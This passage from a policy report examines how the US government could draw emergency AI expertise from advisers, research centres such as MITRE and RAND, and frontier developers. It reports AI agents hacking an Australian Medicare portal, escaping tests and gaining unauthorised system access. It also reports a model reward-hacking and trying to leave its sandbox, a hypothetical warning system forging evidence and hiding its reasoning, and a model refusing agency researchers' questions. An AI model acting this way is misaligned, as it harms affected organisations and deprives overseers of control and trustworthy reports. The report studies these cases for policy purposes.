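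Sacks has since moved to an advisory role. By July 2026 he was co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to a critical profile by the Revolving Door Project, *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

His case is only a partial guide to emergencies, because he advised on policy over many months, while an emergency specialist would examine one company's system. But it shows that a waiver can be legally sufficient and still damage trust. If an engineer with a waiver told the public that her employer's model was safe, many people would doubt her even if she was right.

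### Recusal and the Army's technology executives

Recusal means staying out of matters where one has a conflict of interest. It is quick and easy, and it works well if the agency has someone else who can do the job. An experiment the US Army began in June 2025 shows what an agency can lose through recusal.

The U.S. Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. The four were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. The Army's announcement, *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), describes them as part-time senior advisers for targeted projects. In June 2026 the Army added three more, from Cloudflare, the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures and the founding team of Facebook's AI research group.

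Critics object that executives are advising an institution that their companies earn money from. The Next Web reported that members' companies held billions of dollars in defence contracts. The Army was also slow to explain the rules. Weeks after the first four joined, an official told Defense One (2025) that there was no answer yet on which projects they would work on, and little detail on how they should conduct themselves.

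The Army says it keeps the tech executives in Detachment 201 away from conflicts of interest. At the launch, a spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that they would advise on broad subjects such as how to recruit and train technical staff. A year later, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), the Army said that members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. One official described "very tight guardrails" and said that Sankar, for example, could not deal with AI programmes in his reserve role but had been very helpful on managing talent.

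This rule is a good answer to the critics if the Army enforces it, but it also prevents the chief technology officer of a major AI contractor from helping the Army with AI programmes. That may be acceptable for a peacetime advisory unit, which can still learn from him about recruitment. But an agency that called him in an emergency would want his help with AI, which such a rule would forbid.

Agencies can reduce the problem by drawing on specialists from several companies. If one developer's model fails, specialists from another might be able to take over, provided their employer wouldn't gain too directly from the result. The agency needs to know each person's employer and holdings beforehand, because sorting out seven people's investments on the first night of an emergency would take time from the technical work.

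### Information barriers

Agencies can also set up "ethical walls", which keep a borrowed expert away from particular information or decisions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest them as a supplement to special government employee status, especially for people from companies. For instance, a wall could let an engineer study a suspected backdoor without seeing a rival's prices, its plans for new models or the government's thinking about future contracts.

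A wall is much less effective if the sensitive information is what the expert has to examine. The engineer can't search a rival's model for a backdoor without learning something about how it works, and she will still know it when she returns to her regular job. The agency could give her only the parts she needs, but early in an emergency nobody may know which parts those are.

Walls also don't make an illegal assignment legal, because Section 208 bars the engineer from taking part in the investigation however little of it she can see. A wall can make her recusal credible by showing that she had no access to the work she was supposed to avoid. Using her knowledge before any incident would also be safer. Teaching government staff general methods of looking for backdoors is probably not work on a particular matter, so the conflict might never arise.

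### Contracting moves the conflict to the company

O'Brien and colleagues explain that if an agency hires a company under a contract instead of appointing its engineers, those engineers generally don't face the conflict-of-interest restrictions that apply to federal employees, and shares in their own employer don't raise the same concern. So the same engineer, with the same $2 million, might be able to legally run tests as a contractor that would be a crime for her to run as a temporary federal employee.

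Contractors can only advise, so officials who spot bias in the advice can limit the harm it does. But a contractor can still have an organisational conflict of interest, which arises when its business interests bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage over competitors. A developer investigating its own model would have a strong reason to find nothing wrong, and one investigating a rival's model might be too eager to find fault.

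The power-grid scenario in the surge report shows how the unfair advantage could arise. The task force plans to replace the compromised defence system. A developer that helped diagnose the fault would have a commercial reason to recommend replacement over repair. It would also know more than its competitors about what the grid operators needed, which would help it win the contract for the new system.

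Agencies have to guard against both kinds of advantage. They could bar the company that diagnoses the problem from bidding to supply the replacement, but a company that hoped to sell the replacement might then decline to help with the diagnosis. Because there are so few frontier developers, the government could lose either its best investigator or one of its few possible suppliers.

A contractor that builds no frontier models would have fewer conflicts of interest, though some of its customers could still be developers. Its engineers would probably know less about the newest systems, so the agency would give up some skill for advice it could more easily trust.

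## Federally funded research centres: MITRE, RAND and others

Federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) have less to gain commercially from their advice than other US government contractors. Universities, nonprofits and companies run them, but each centre works mainly for the agency that sponsors it, can see data that ordinary contractors can't, and may not use that access to compete with companies for work. In an emergency, their staff could probably start sooner than any other outside experts. Their main weakness is that they don't build frontier models, so they will often need help from people who do.

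Twelve agencies sponsored 41 of these centres in February 2026, according to Gallo's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), a guide from the research service that advises Congress. Federal agencies funded more than $31 billion of research and development at the centres in fiscal 2024. Sixteen are Energy Department national laboratories, which O'Brien and colleagues treat as part of the government because they work so closely with it. The other 25 include the centres run by MITRE, RAND, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Carnegie Mellon University.

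### What makes a centre different from other contractors

Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, sets out the main rules for these centres (FFRDCs). An agency may sponsor an FFRDC to meet a special long-term research need that its own staff and ordinary contractors could not meet as well. The agency and the operator sign a sponsoring agreement for up to five years, which they can renew after a review. Some of these relationships have lasted decades, such as RAND's operation of Project Air Force since 1946.

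Agencies must normally let suppliers compete for their contracts, but the law exempts FFRDCs. A sponsor can therefore give its centre a task without advertising it or comparing bids, which make up the slowest part of ordinary contracting.

The centre also gets unusual access to government data and to confidential data from the government's suppliers. In return, it must act in the public interest, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest and tell its sponsor everything about its affairs. It may not use its privileged information or facilities to compete with private companies.

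These rules would help in the power-grid scenario, where a developer that diagnosed the faulty defence system might recommend replacing it in the hope of selling the replacement. An FFRDC could diagnose the system but could not compete to replace it. However, the ban on competing doesn't cover the centre's parent organisation, which could in principle bid for work that its own centre had recommended. An agency should settle whether the parent may bid before it asks the centre for a recommendation.

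FFRDCs also partly avoid the pay problem, because their staff work for the operator and federal limits on pay and hiring mostly don't apply. An FFRDC can offer an AI engineer more than an agency can, though probably less than a frontier developer can.

Under the regulation, the long relationship should give the sponsor a "quick response capability". The Federal Acquisition Regulation's rewritten *FAR Part 35* (2025) moves the FFRDC rules to subpart 35.4, so newer documents may cite that number instead.

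### Sponsors and everyone else

An emergency request is fairly simple for an agency that already sponsors a suitable centre. Officials describe the work, check that it falls within the centre's purpose, find the money and place the order. At the Pentagon, the centre's primary sponsor must approve all work before it goes on contract, so someone with that authority needs to be reachable at the weekend.

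An agency without its own centre can use another agency's, but only for work that it can't get from the private sector. That condition could be hard to meet in an AI emergency, because most of the experts work in the private sector. A cybersecurity company, for example, could reasonably say that it could search a model for a backdoor. The agency's best answer would be that it needed someone with clearances, access to government data and no commercial interest in the result, and that no company offered all three.

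The table lists the centres that matter most here and the federal research money each spent in fiscal 2024. The figures come from Gallo and cover every subject, from aviation to health care. Nobody publishes a separate total for AI.

| Operator | Centre | Sponsor | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | National Security Engineering Center | Defense | $1,431.7 million |
| MITRE | Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury, Veterans Affairs and Social Security | $281.2 million |
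| MITRE | Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Homeland Security | $250.3 million |
| MITRE | CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | Health and Human Services | $248.8 million |
| MITRE | Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Transportation | $163.8 million |
| MITRE | National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | NIST | $23.6 million |
| RAND | Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | Homeland Security | $77.6 million |
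| RAND | National Defense Research Institute | Defense | $71.5 million |
| RAND | Project Air Force | Defense | $47.8 million |
| RAND | Arroyo Center | Defense | $37.7 million |
| MIT | Lincoln Laboratory | Defense | $1,360.6 million |
| Carnegie Mellon | Software Engineering Institute | Defense | $147.4 million |

MITRE's six centres spent about $2.4 billion between them, roughly ten times as much as RAND's four. They also cover most of the agencies with a role in AI security. The June 2026 executive order gave roles to the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and NIST. The Treasury and NIST each sponsor a MITRE centre, and so do the departments that house the NSA and CISA. Whichever of them led a response would probably have some contractual route to MITRE.

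NIST's centre would be an obvious place for CAISI, which is part of NIST, to look for extra people. The centre specialises in cybersecurity, the skill that AI evaluators most often lack, and it spent more than twice CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. The Treasury's centre, however, exists to modernise the systems of large agencies, and officials might have trouble arguing that searching for a backdoor falls within that purpose.

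### What MITRE and RAND know about AI

O'Brien and colleagues say that MITRE runs AI security projects on subjects ranging from red-teaming to assurance (evidence that a system is safe to rely on). MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods people use to attack AI systems, and a scheme for organisations to share reports of AI incidents.

A catalogue can save time, though it can't diagnose a new failure. Specialists from different fields have trouble understanding one another, but if a power company's engineers and a government red team both describe what they see in ATLAS's terms, they can tell whether they are looking at the same attack. Incident reports could similarly show whether a strange failure has happened elsewhere. Both the catalogue and the reports depend on people having contributed beforehand, and a company has little reason to publicise its own failures.

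RAND is closer to a policy institute, but it has done a lot of research on how to protect model weights and how adversaries could use AI. Its work on weights is relevant to the scenario in which hackers steal a model with strong biological design abilities and give it away online. It would be too late to protect that copy, but RAND's specialists could still help work out how the thieves got in and whether they could do the same at other developers.

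Both organisations also work outside their FFRDCs. The FFRDC rules, with their special access and strict duties, apply only to work done under an FFRDC contract, whatever its subject. They apply if MITRE red-teams a military model under the National Security Engineering Center's contract, but not if it tests the same kind of model for a private customer. Similarly, they cover a RAND task for Project Air Force but not research that a philanthropist pays RAND to do, even if the same person does both.

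This matters more for RAND, because philanthropists fund some of its AI research. A donor is less of a worry than a shareholder, since the donor has no product that RAND's findings could damage. But donors' views on how dangerous AI is can influence which questions researchers study. In an emergency, an official who receives advice from RAND should ask which contract or donor paid for the research behind it. Asking takes a minute and doesn't imply that the research is wrong.

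In 2019 the GAO found that all five of the Pentagon's study and analysis centres had conflict-of-interest policies and practices in line with the rules, which is some reassurance about the FFRDC side. RAND runs three of the five centres on the current list. However, the GAO's review covered defence research in general and took place several years before AI became so contested.

### Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute

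MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, which develops AI tools for the Pentagon. The laboratory spends about as much as MITRE's defence centre, and it builds and tests prototypes, whereas RAND's centres mostly produce analysis. If a military AI system failed, Lincoln would be one of the better places to find engineers who understood both the software and the sensors that feed it.

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon is a precedent for basing emergency response in an FFRDC. After the Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988, the institute became home to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps people report software flaws and respond to attacks. In computer security then, as in AI security now, the experts worked for many different employers, and nobody had a list of whom to call.

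An FFRDC was a sensible home for such a team because a company might hesitate to report a flaw to a competitor or an intelligence agency, and a university-run centre was neither. The same reasoning applies to frontier developers today.

The comparison is weaker on the technical side. Researchers who receive a copy of a worm can take it apart on their own computers. With a closed AI model, the developer has the weights, the training records and the logs, and an outside team can do only as much as the developer allows. A coordination centre for AI would need access agreements with developers, and the CERT precedent doesn't show how to get them.

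### The spending ceiling at defence centres

Congress limits how much the Pentagon can use its ten FFRDCs. The limit is now set in dollars, though people usually describe it as a ceiling on "staff-years of technical effort". The defence appropriations for fiscal 2026 allowed no more than $2,886.3 million for professional technical staff at these centres, of which at most $461.3 million could go to the study and analysis centres, such as RAND's. The Pentagon also has to report how many staff-years it plans to give each centre in the following year.

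Defence officials told the GAO in 2018 that demand for the centres was much greater than the ceiling allowed, so they had to put some projects off until later years. If that is still true, the centres have few specialists to spare in an emergency.

But a surge would be small compared with the ceiling. Suppose the Pentagon needed 50 FFRDC specialists for three months, or 12.5 staff-years. At $500,000 per staff-year, a deliberately high guess, they would cost $6.25 million, about 0.2% of the ceiling. The Pentagon could make room by delaying a few other projects, but it would be difficult to get their sponsors to agree quickly, especially near the end of the fiscal year, when a centre may have used most of its allowance.

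The ceiling does not apply to staff time paid for from the national and military intelligence programmes, which could cover some work on a hostile state's attack. It also does not apply when a defence centre works for a civilian agency. The Department of Homeland Security could therefore pay Lincoln Laboratory to examine a compromised grid system without drawing on the Pentagon's allowance, provided the department could not get the work from a private company.

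The ban on new centres is stricter. The same law bars the Pentagon from using the money to set up another FFRDC, even as a separate unit of an organisation that already runs one. Gallo notes that Congress has repeated the ban every year since 1993. An FFRDC devoted to AI emergencies would need a civilian sponsor or a change in the law. A civilian agency would first have to establish that no existing organisation could meet the need and that the agency itself had enough expertise to judge the centre's work. Expanding the AI work of an existing centre would almost certainly be quicker.

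### University-affiliated research centres

UARCs are easy to confuse with FFRDCs, partly because universities run some of both. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute are FFRDCs. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University and the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security at the University of Maryland are UARCs, and O'Brien and colleagues identify these two as relevant to AI.

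All 15 UARCs have sponsors in the Pentagon. Like FFRDCs, they have long relationships with their sponsors, access to sensitive information and a duty to avoid conflicts of interest, and they can receive work without competition. But a UARC must belong to a university and have education as part of its mission. It is also freer to compete for public and private contracts.

| | FFRDC | UARC |
|---|---|---|
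| Number | 41 | 15 |
| Sponsors | Twelve federal agencies | Parts of the Pentagon |
| Operator | University, nonprofit or company | University |
| Competing for other research contracts | Heavily restricted | More freedom |
| Approval of defence work | Primary sponsor approves each task before it goes on contract | Sponsoring service or agency oversees policy and contracts |
| Fiscal 2026 staff-cost ceiling | Applies to defence centres | Does not mention UARCs |

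These differences mostly favour UARCs in an emergency. The Pentagon can use them without using any of its FFRDC allowance, and approval may be a little simpler. Their freedom to compete is a disadvantage, because a UARC that also works for AI companies could have a commercial interest in an incident. UARCs also vary in size, with federal commitments to a single centre ranging from $355,000 to $963 million in fiscal 2023, so advice to use a UARC is not very useful unless it names one.

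### A warning system that hides its reasons

O'Brien and colleagues judge that FFRDCs are probably the government's most accessible source of outside talent in the near term, but cannot supply enough people on their own. They base this on the centres' existing contracts, their experience of government and their much higher proportion of citizens with security clearances compared with private companies. The judgement is reasonable, but they give no headcounts or mobilisation times to support it. One of their own scenarios would be a good test of it.

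In this scenario, the Pentagon has installed a classified AI system that analyses intelligence for signs of military threats. The system raises the alert level for two task forces in the Indo-Pacific and reports with high confidence that an attack is coming. Analysts find no evidence of this in satellite images, intercepted signals or reports from human sources. When they ask the system for an explanation, it produces forged satellite data, irrelevant social media posts and fake voice recordings of the adversary's leaders.

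Overriding the system could leave American forces unprepared for a real attack, but believing a false warning could start a war. Specialists eventually discover that the model's weights have drifted during months of learning from live data. It now relies far too heavily on a few features, so it treats minor exercises as preparations for a major attack. It has also learned to evade human checks and conceal its reasoning.

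FFRDC staff would be very useful on the first day. A cleared engineer at Lincoln Laboratory might start that afternoon, if the Pentagon office in charge accepted the clearance, while an uncleared specialist from a private company might wait five to eight months to see the classified data, going by the official averages for Top Secret. Engineers who know the satellites could compare the system's data with the originals and show that it had been forged. RAND's military analysts could say whether the exercises looked unusual. Those two findings might be enough to stop a bad decision before anyone understood the model.

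Engineers could also find the drift if the Pentagon had kept a copy of the original weights. They would run the old and new versions on the same data and look for where the answers diverged. That takes skill and computing power, but not experience building a frontier model.

Explaining the concealment would be much harder. In the scenario, existing techniques for making the system's reasoning visible aren't good enough, so specialists have to develop new ones. The people most likely to do that quickly are those who study the same behaviour in the newest models every day, and most of them work for frontier developers or a few nonprofits. If a frontier developer had supplied the original model, its engineers would also know how they trained it.

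The surge report's judgement therefore holds up well in this case, since FFRDCs can establish what is happening, though they may need others to explain why. FFRDCs would be less useful if someone jailbroke a commercial chatbot to design a pathogen, because the most useful evidence would be the developer's own logs and safeguards. An FFRDC has special access to the data of the government and its suppliers, but this gives it no right to enter a private company's systems. Its clearances would help with intelligence about the attacker but not much with the model.

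### Independence from the sponsor

FFRDCs are more independent of AI companies than most outside experts, but they depend heavily on the agencies that fund them, which is a problem when the failed system belongs to one of those agencies.

Systems engineering centres, such as MITRE's for the Pentagon, help agencies choose designs, specify requirements and test whether the finished system works. In the warning-system scenario, the centre that knows the system best might be the one that helped approve it. Its engineers would then have to investigate whether their own tests had missed something. Even if they were honest, they could easily start from the same mistaken assumptions.

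The Pentagon can avoid this by asking a different centre to check the findings. It has ten, run by seven operators, so it should be able to find one that wasn't involved. Finding a neutral second opinion among the few frontier developers would be harder.

The duty of full disclosure can also make developers cautious. A company that gives its model to an FFRDC should assume the sponsoring agency can find out what the centre learned. A developer that didn't want military officials to examine its model would gain little by giving it to a Pentagon centre instead. It might be more comfortable with NIST's centre, although MITRE runs that too.

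### Cost and quality

Companies that compete for government work have complained about FFRDCs for decades. The Professional Services Council, their trade association, says the private sector's systems engineers are now as good as the centres' or better, and that reforms have produced plenty of firms without conflicts of interest. The association's members would gain if the centres lost work. But the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also said in 1997 that the lack of competition for much FFRDC work was not justified.

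The Defense Business Board judged in 2016 that for-profit companies could provide most of the technical services once available only from an FFRDC, but that there were still good reasons to use one. These included avoiding conflicts of interest, handling companies' confidential information and drawing on long experience. All three apply to an AI emergency, especially if investigators have to look inside models from rival developers.

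The Energy Department's experience also suggests that competition achieves less than its supporters expect. After it began opening its laboratory contracts to competition, the department reported that most new operators did no better overall than the old ones. Each competition took around 18 months, and preparing a bid cost a contractor $3 million to $5 million. The department was partly judging its own decisions, but it had no obvious reason to understate the benefits of a policy it had carried out.

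For a response lasting a few weeks, picking the right centre matters much more than the price. Gallo describes two GAO reports that give some cause for concern. In 2022 the GAO found that the Pentagon office overseeing all the defence centres lacked yearly information on their performance. In 2024 it found that the Department of Homeland Security's review process could miss some projects its agencies gave to FFRDCs, and that the department wasn't analysing users' feedback properly.

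An official in an emergency could therefore know that a centre was available but not whether it had anyone good at finding backdoors. The sponsors could find out now by asking each centre for the names, skills and clearances of its AI security staff. They could also check whether CAISI's agreements with frontier developers allow FFRDC staff to test unreleased models. If the agreements don't, the outside experts who are easiest to call may spend the first days of an emergency waiting for access to the model.

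## Frontier AI developers

When an advanced AI model fails, the company that built it can usually explain why faster than anyone else, because its staff know how they trained the model and control its weights, logs and safeguards. But the company also has the most to lose from what investigators find. Events in 2026 showed that governments can't assume a developer will warn them promptly, or be on good terms with them when they need help.

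### What only the developer knows

In February 2026, Anthropic staff training a model called Mythos Preview noticed that it kept writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the behavior to other training tasks whose instructions did mention one. Staff discarded three days of training, went back to a copy of the model saved before the behavior began, and changed the tasks.

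An outside expert could have spotted the odd notes, but explaining them required knowledge of the training tasks, and undoing the habit this way required a saved copy of the model. Investigators looking for a planted backdoor in the power-grid scenario would also want both.

Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Investigators in an emergency would want to read that reasoning, and only the developer could tell them whether a training mistake had made it less trustworthy. Faults in Anthropic's internal software caused the mistake, and an engineer new to the code could easily have missed them.

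There are so many logs that they are hard to use without the developer. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data for possible misbehaviour by its agents, using about 7,000 dedicated chips and spending more than $500,000 a day. CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would pay for less than three weeks of that review.

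Developers also know which safeguards were running. Anthropic's public models have filters that block prohibited hacking, while the versions it gives to cybersecurity testers have weaker filters. An investigator who tested the public version might therefore fail to reproduce what a tester's version did.

Even so, a developer's knowledge of its own models has gaps. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments (the simulated tasks its models practise on) faster than its systems could check them. Staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. In April the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems during the freeze.

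### Skills that work on other companies' models

Much of what developers' staff know also applies to rivals' models. Anthropic deliberately trained one model on 80 flawed environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it, and attacked other organisations' simulated systems. Some of the tests drew on details OpenAI published about its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

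An Anthropic researcher who joined an investigation at OpenAI would know to ask whether the model had learned to cheat during training, but would not know which of OpenAI's tasks had taught it to cheat or where to find the records.

| Tied to one company's model | Useful on any model |
|---|---|
| Which data and tasks staff used to train it | How training mistakes lead to bad behaviour |
| Where its logs are and what they leave out | How to search logs for signs of cheating or escape |
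| Which safeguards were on, and who can change them | How attackers get past safeguards |
| Where the saved copies are and how to run them | How to vary a test to find what triggers a behaviour |

In an emergency, a government would do better to borrow specialists from other AI companies than engineers from the developer whose model failed, if ethics lawyers will clear them. The developer's engineers know the model, but they are most useful at their own company, where the tools and logs are, and conflict-of-interest law would probably bar them from working on the incident if they became federal employees. Specialists from other companies can design their own tests and challenge what the developer's engineers report.

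### Reasons to help and to refuse

An emergency increases a company's need for its own experts as well as the government's need for them. If the company's own model has failed, every engineer it lends is one fewer working on the repair. If a rival's model has failed, the company will want to check whether its own has the same flaw. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had escaped prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. Anthropic then reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

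A developer's legal position can also delay its help. Suppose hackers steal a model's weights and someone uses the model to design a pathogen. The developer is the victim of the theft, but investigators may suspect it of careless security, and its logs are the main evidence of how the thieves got in. Its lawyers will probably want to check what its engineers tell the government, which could delay an urgent response by hours.

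O'Brien and colleagues expect disputes over who directs lent staff, how much time they give, and when competitors' employees may see one another's intellectual property. To limit what a rival's specialist sees, the specialist could write a test for a government engineer to run and receive only the results. This would be slower, and the specialist might miss something that direct access would reveal.

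Companies also have selfish reasons to help. Taking part can limit the harm to their reputation if their model is involved, and it can bring better access to officials, more information and perhaps contracts. Employees return with useful contacts. But a company that helps with the diagnosis can also influence it. Who pays for the damage may depend on whether investigators blame the model, the customer's set-up or an attacker.

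Some of the motives for helping are public-spirited. O'Brien and colleagues think that public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic, may be particularly willing to help in an emergency, and that a sense of purpose could draw individuals into short-term service. In 2026, many Anthropic employees signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. Signing a letter is much easier than leaving a job for two months, but the letter suggests that some staff would volunteer if their employer gave them leave.

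### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's delay in reporting a break-in at an Australian government website is the best evidence so far of what can happen when a government depends on a developer to warn it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November 2026.

- **19 June:** An OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacks into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieves public and non-public data.
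- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of billions of agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** Agency staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline.
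- **17 September:** The directorate helps arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, to take place five days later.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

OpenAI therefore knew about the break-in for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it should have warned the affected organisations much sooner, even with partial information.

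OpenAI's caution is harder to defend because the breach was not clearly minor from the start. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the Australian government also rated the impact as low, but nobody outside OpenAI could judge that until 10 September. Once the agency had the email, it could search its own logs to check whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described.

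The Australian government was slow too. It took five days to confirm the flaw and nine to tell its own AI specialists. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, said his team had concentrated on verifying the problem, fixing it and looking for further damage. Doing this first was sensible for a small breach of an old website. If the agent had still been active, the agency would have needed help much earlier from people who understood AI agents.

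OpenAI could also decide when the public found out. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff saw news reports that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents, and asked whether the company was about to publicise this one. McDonald planned to ask OpenAI not to make the breach public unless both sides agreed.

Australia then needed technical help from a company it was also investigating. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI was providing technical information while a government taskforce considered whether anyone had committed a crime. Asking for help and investigating were both reasonable, but a company that expects a criminal inquiry has less reason to volunteer details.

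Kwon agreed that the break-in might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. A government should be careful how it punishes late disclosure, because the company could have said nothing. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no similar cases involving Australian government websites, but the government has no easy way to check this.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers

Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, as part of an effort it had begun in early April after deciding that the risks were growing faster than its defences. It announced the move on 31 August, a month after disclosing its three incidents, but the effort predates that disclosure.

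Researchers also moved from training new models to working on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before it could return to its usual work. Most had done so by early summer.

That is many more people than the US government could gather, and about seven times CAISI's staff in late 2025. Anthropic needed no clearances, contracts or job descriptions to move them. Their tasks included cutting the number of accounts with access to model weights and blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default. Most of them had been building products, which suggests that ordinary software engineers can do much of the defensive work if specialists direct them.

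Developers have staff a government could borrow, and their managers can redeploy them in weeks. But a company that has stopped work on its own products to fix its security is unlikely to lend its best security engineers. It may also need them for more than 60 days, the limit on the type of emergency appointment that best suits company staff.

Anthropic says that the effort also overlooked evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran for the company, and the July incidents occurred in one of those outside environments. The company had been checking only a sample of the records from most evaluations, and only afterwards. A developer chooses which risks to work on first, and a government that relies on it will miss the risks it overlooks. The account of the incidents and the company's checks is Anthropic's own, although it plans to work with METR on an independent review of the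 incidents.

### When the government and a developer fall out

Anthropic's relations with the US government in 2026 show how politics can get in the way of technical help. The company objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons. On 3 March Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, barred its products and services from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws (the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

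The courts have split. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government under one of the laws, finding that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the ban under the other law by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude, Anthropic's model, would be unreliable in military operations. The Pentagon's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency.

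The ban may not last. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported on 18 November that the administration had asked the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

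For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, although other agencies may still use it (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The ban also covers services, so in an emergency it would probably prevent the Pentagon from contracting with Anthropic for engineers. The Pentagon could still try to appoint an engineer individually. A defence research centre investigating a failure of Claude might need special permission just to run the model.

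The Pentagon reasonably argues that a supplier who can refuse in the middle of an operation is a risk. A developer that can refuse to help in an emergency is also a risk. But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that Anthropic had been honest about its restrictions, and punishing a company for that gives others a reason to hide theirs. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation of Supply-Chain* adds that the government may be able to use the ruling against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

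In a second dispute, Anthropic announced on 12 June that it was disabling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because the government had ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted them after saying that the company had addressed the government's safety concerns.

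Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes very poor relations between the administration and Anthropic behind the order. An administration official said Anthropic had released its model knowing that someone could jailbreak it. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. Both could be true, since an agency can approve a model it knows is imperfect. But two sides that disagree this badly about a planned release would struggle to agree quickly on the facts of an emergency.

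The government has not published the order, so it is unclear whether it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A future order that covered a developer's foreign employees could stop some of the people who best understand a model from working on it when the government wants them to repair it.

The quarrel may also explain why Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the top job at CAISI so quickly, but accounts differ. Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick that Burns had been in the job for four days and that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*, cited sources familiar with the matter who said Burns was still going through the paperwork when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead.

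Working relations between technical staff seem to have survived better. Anthropic was still one of the five companies working with CAISI in July, five months after the Pentagon dispute began. An administration that has fallen out with one developer can get general expertise from the others. But if that developer's own model fails, the administration has no substitute for its help, so it needs a technical channel that stays open during a political dispute.

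### Alternatives to borrowing people

A government can also learn what a developer knows by requiring it to hand over information, agreeing on technical contacts in advance, or placing inspectors inside the company. The Medicare case gives a rough idea of what each would have changed.

| Arrangement | What the government gets | Likely effect in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed staff | Skilled people working under its direction | None until OpenAI gave notice, then faster analysis |
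| Compelled information | Notices, logs and documents by a legal deadline | Notice up to four weeks earlier |
| Technical liaisons | Named contacts on both sides who already know each other | No public inbox, and no five-day wait for a call |
| Resident inspectors | Officials who see the company's work from inside | Possibly notice in August, if the inspectors heard about the review |

Requiring companies to share information is the only one of these options that directly addresses a company's silence. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this. A deadline that runs from the day a company confirms an incident would let the company take a month to confirm it, while one that runs from the first suspicion may bring agencies many false alarms. A short early notice followed by a fuller report is probably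 the best compromise, and it fits the lesson Kwon said OpenAI had learned.

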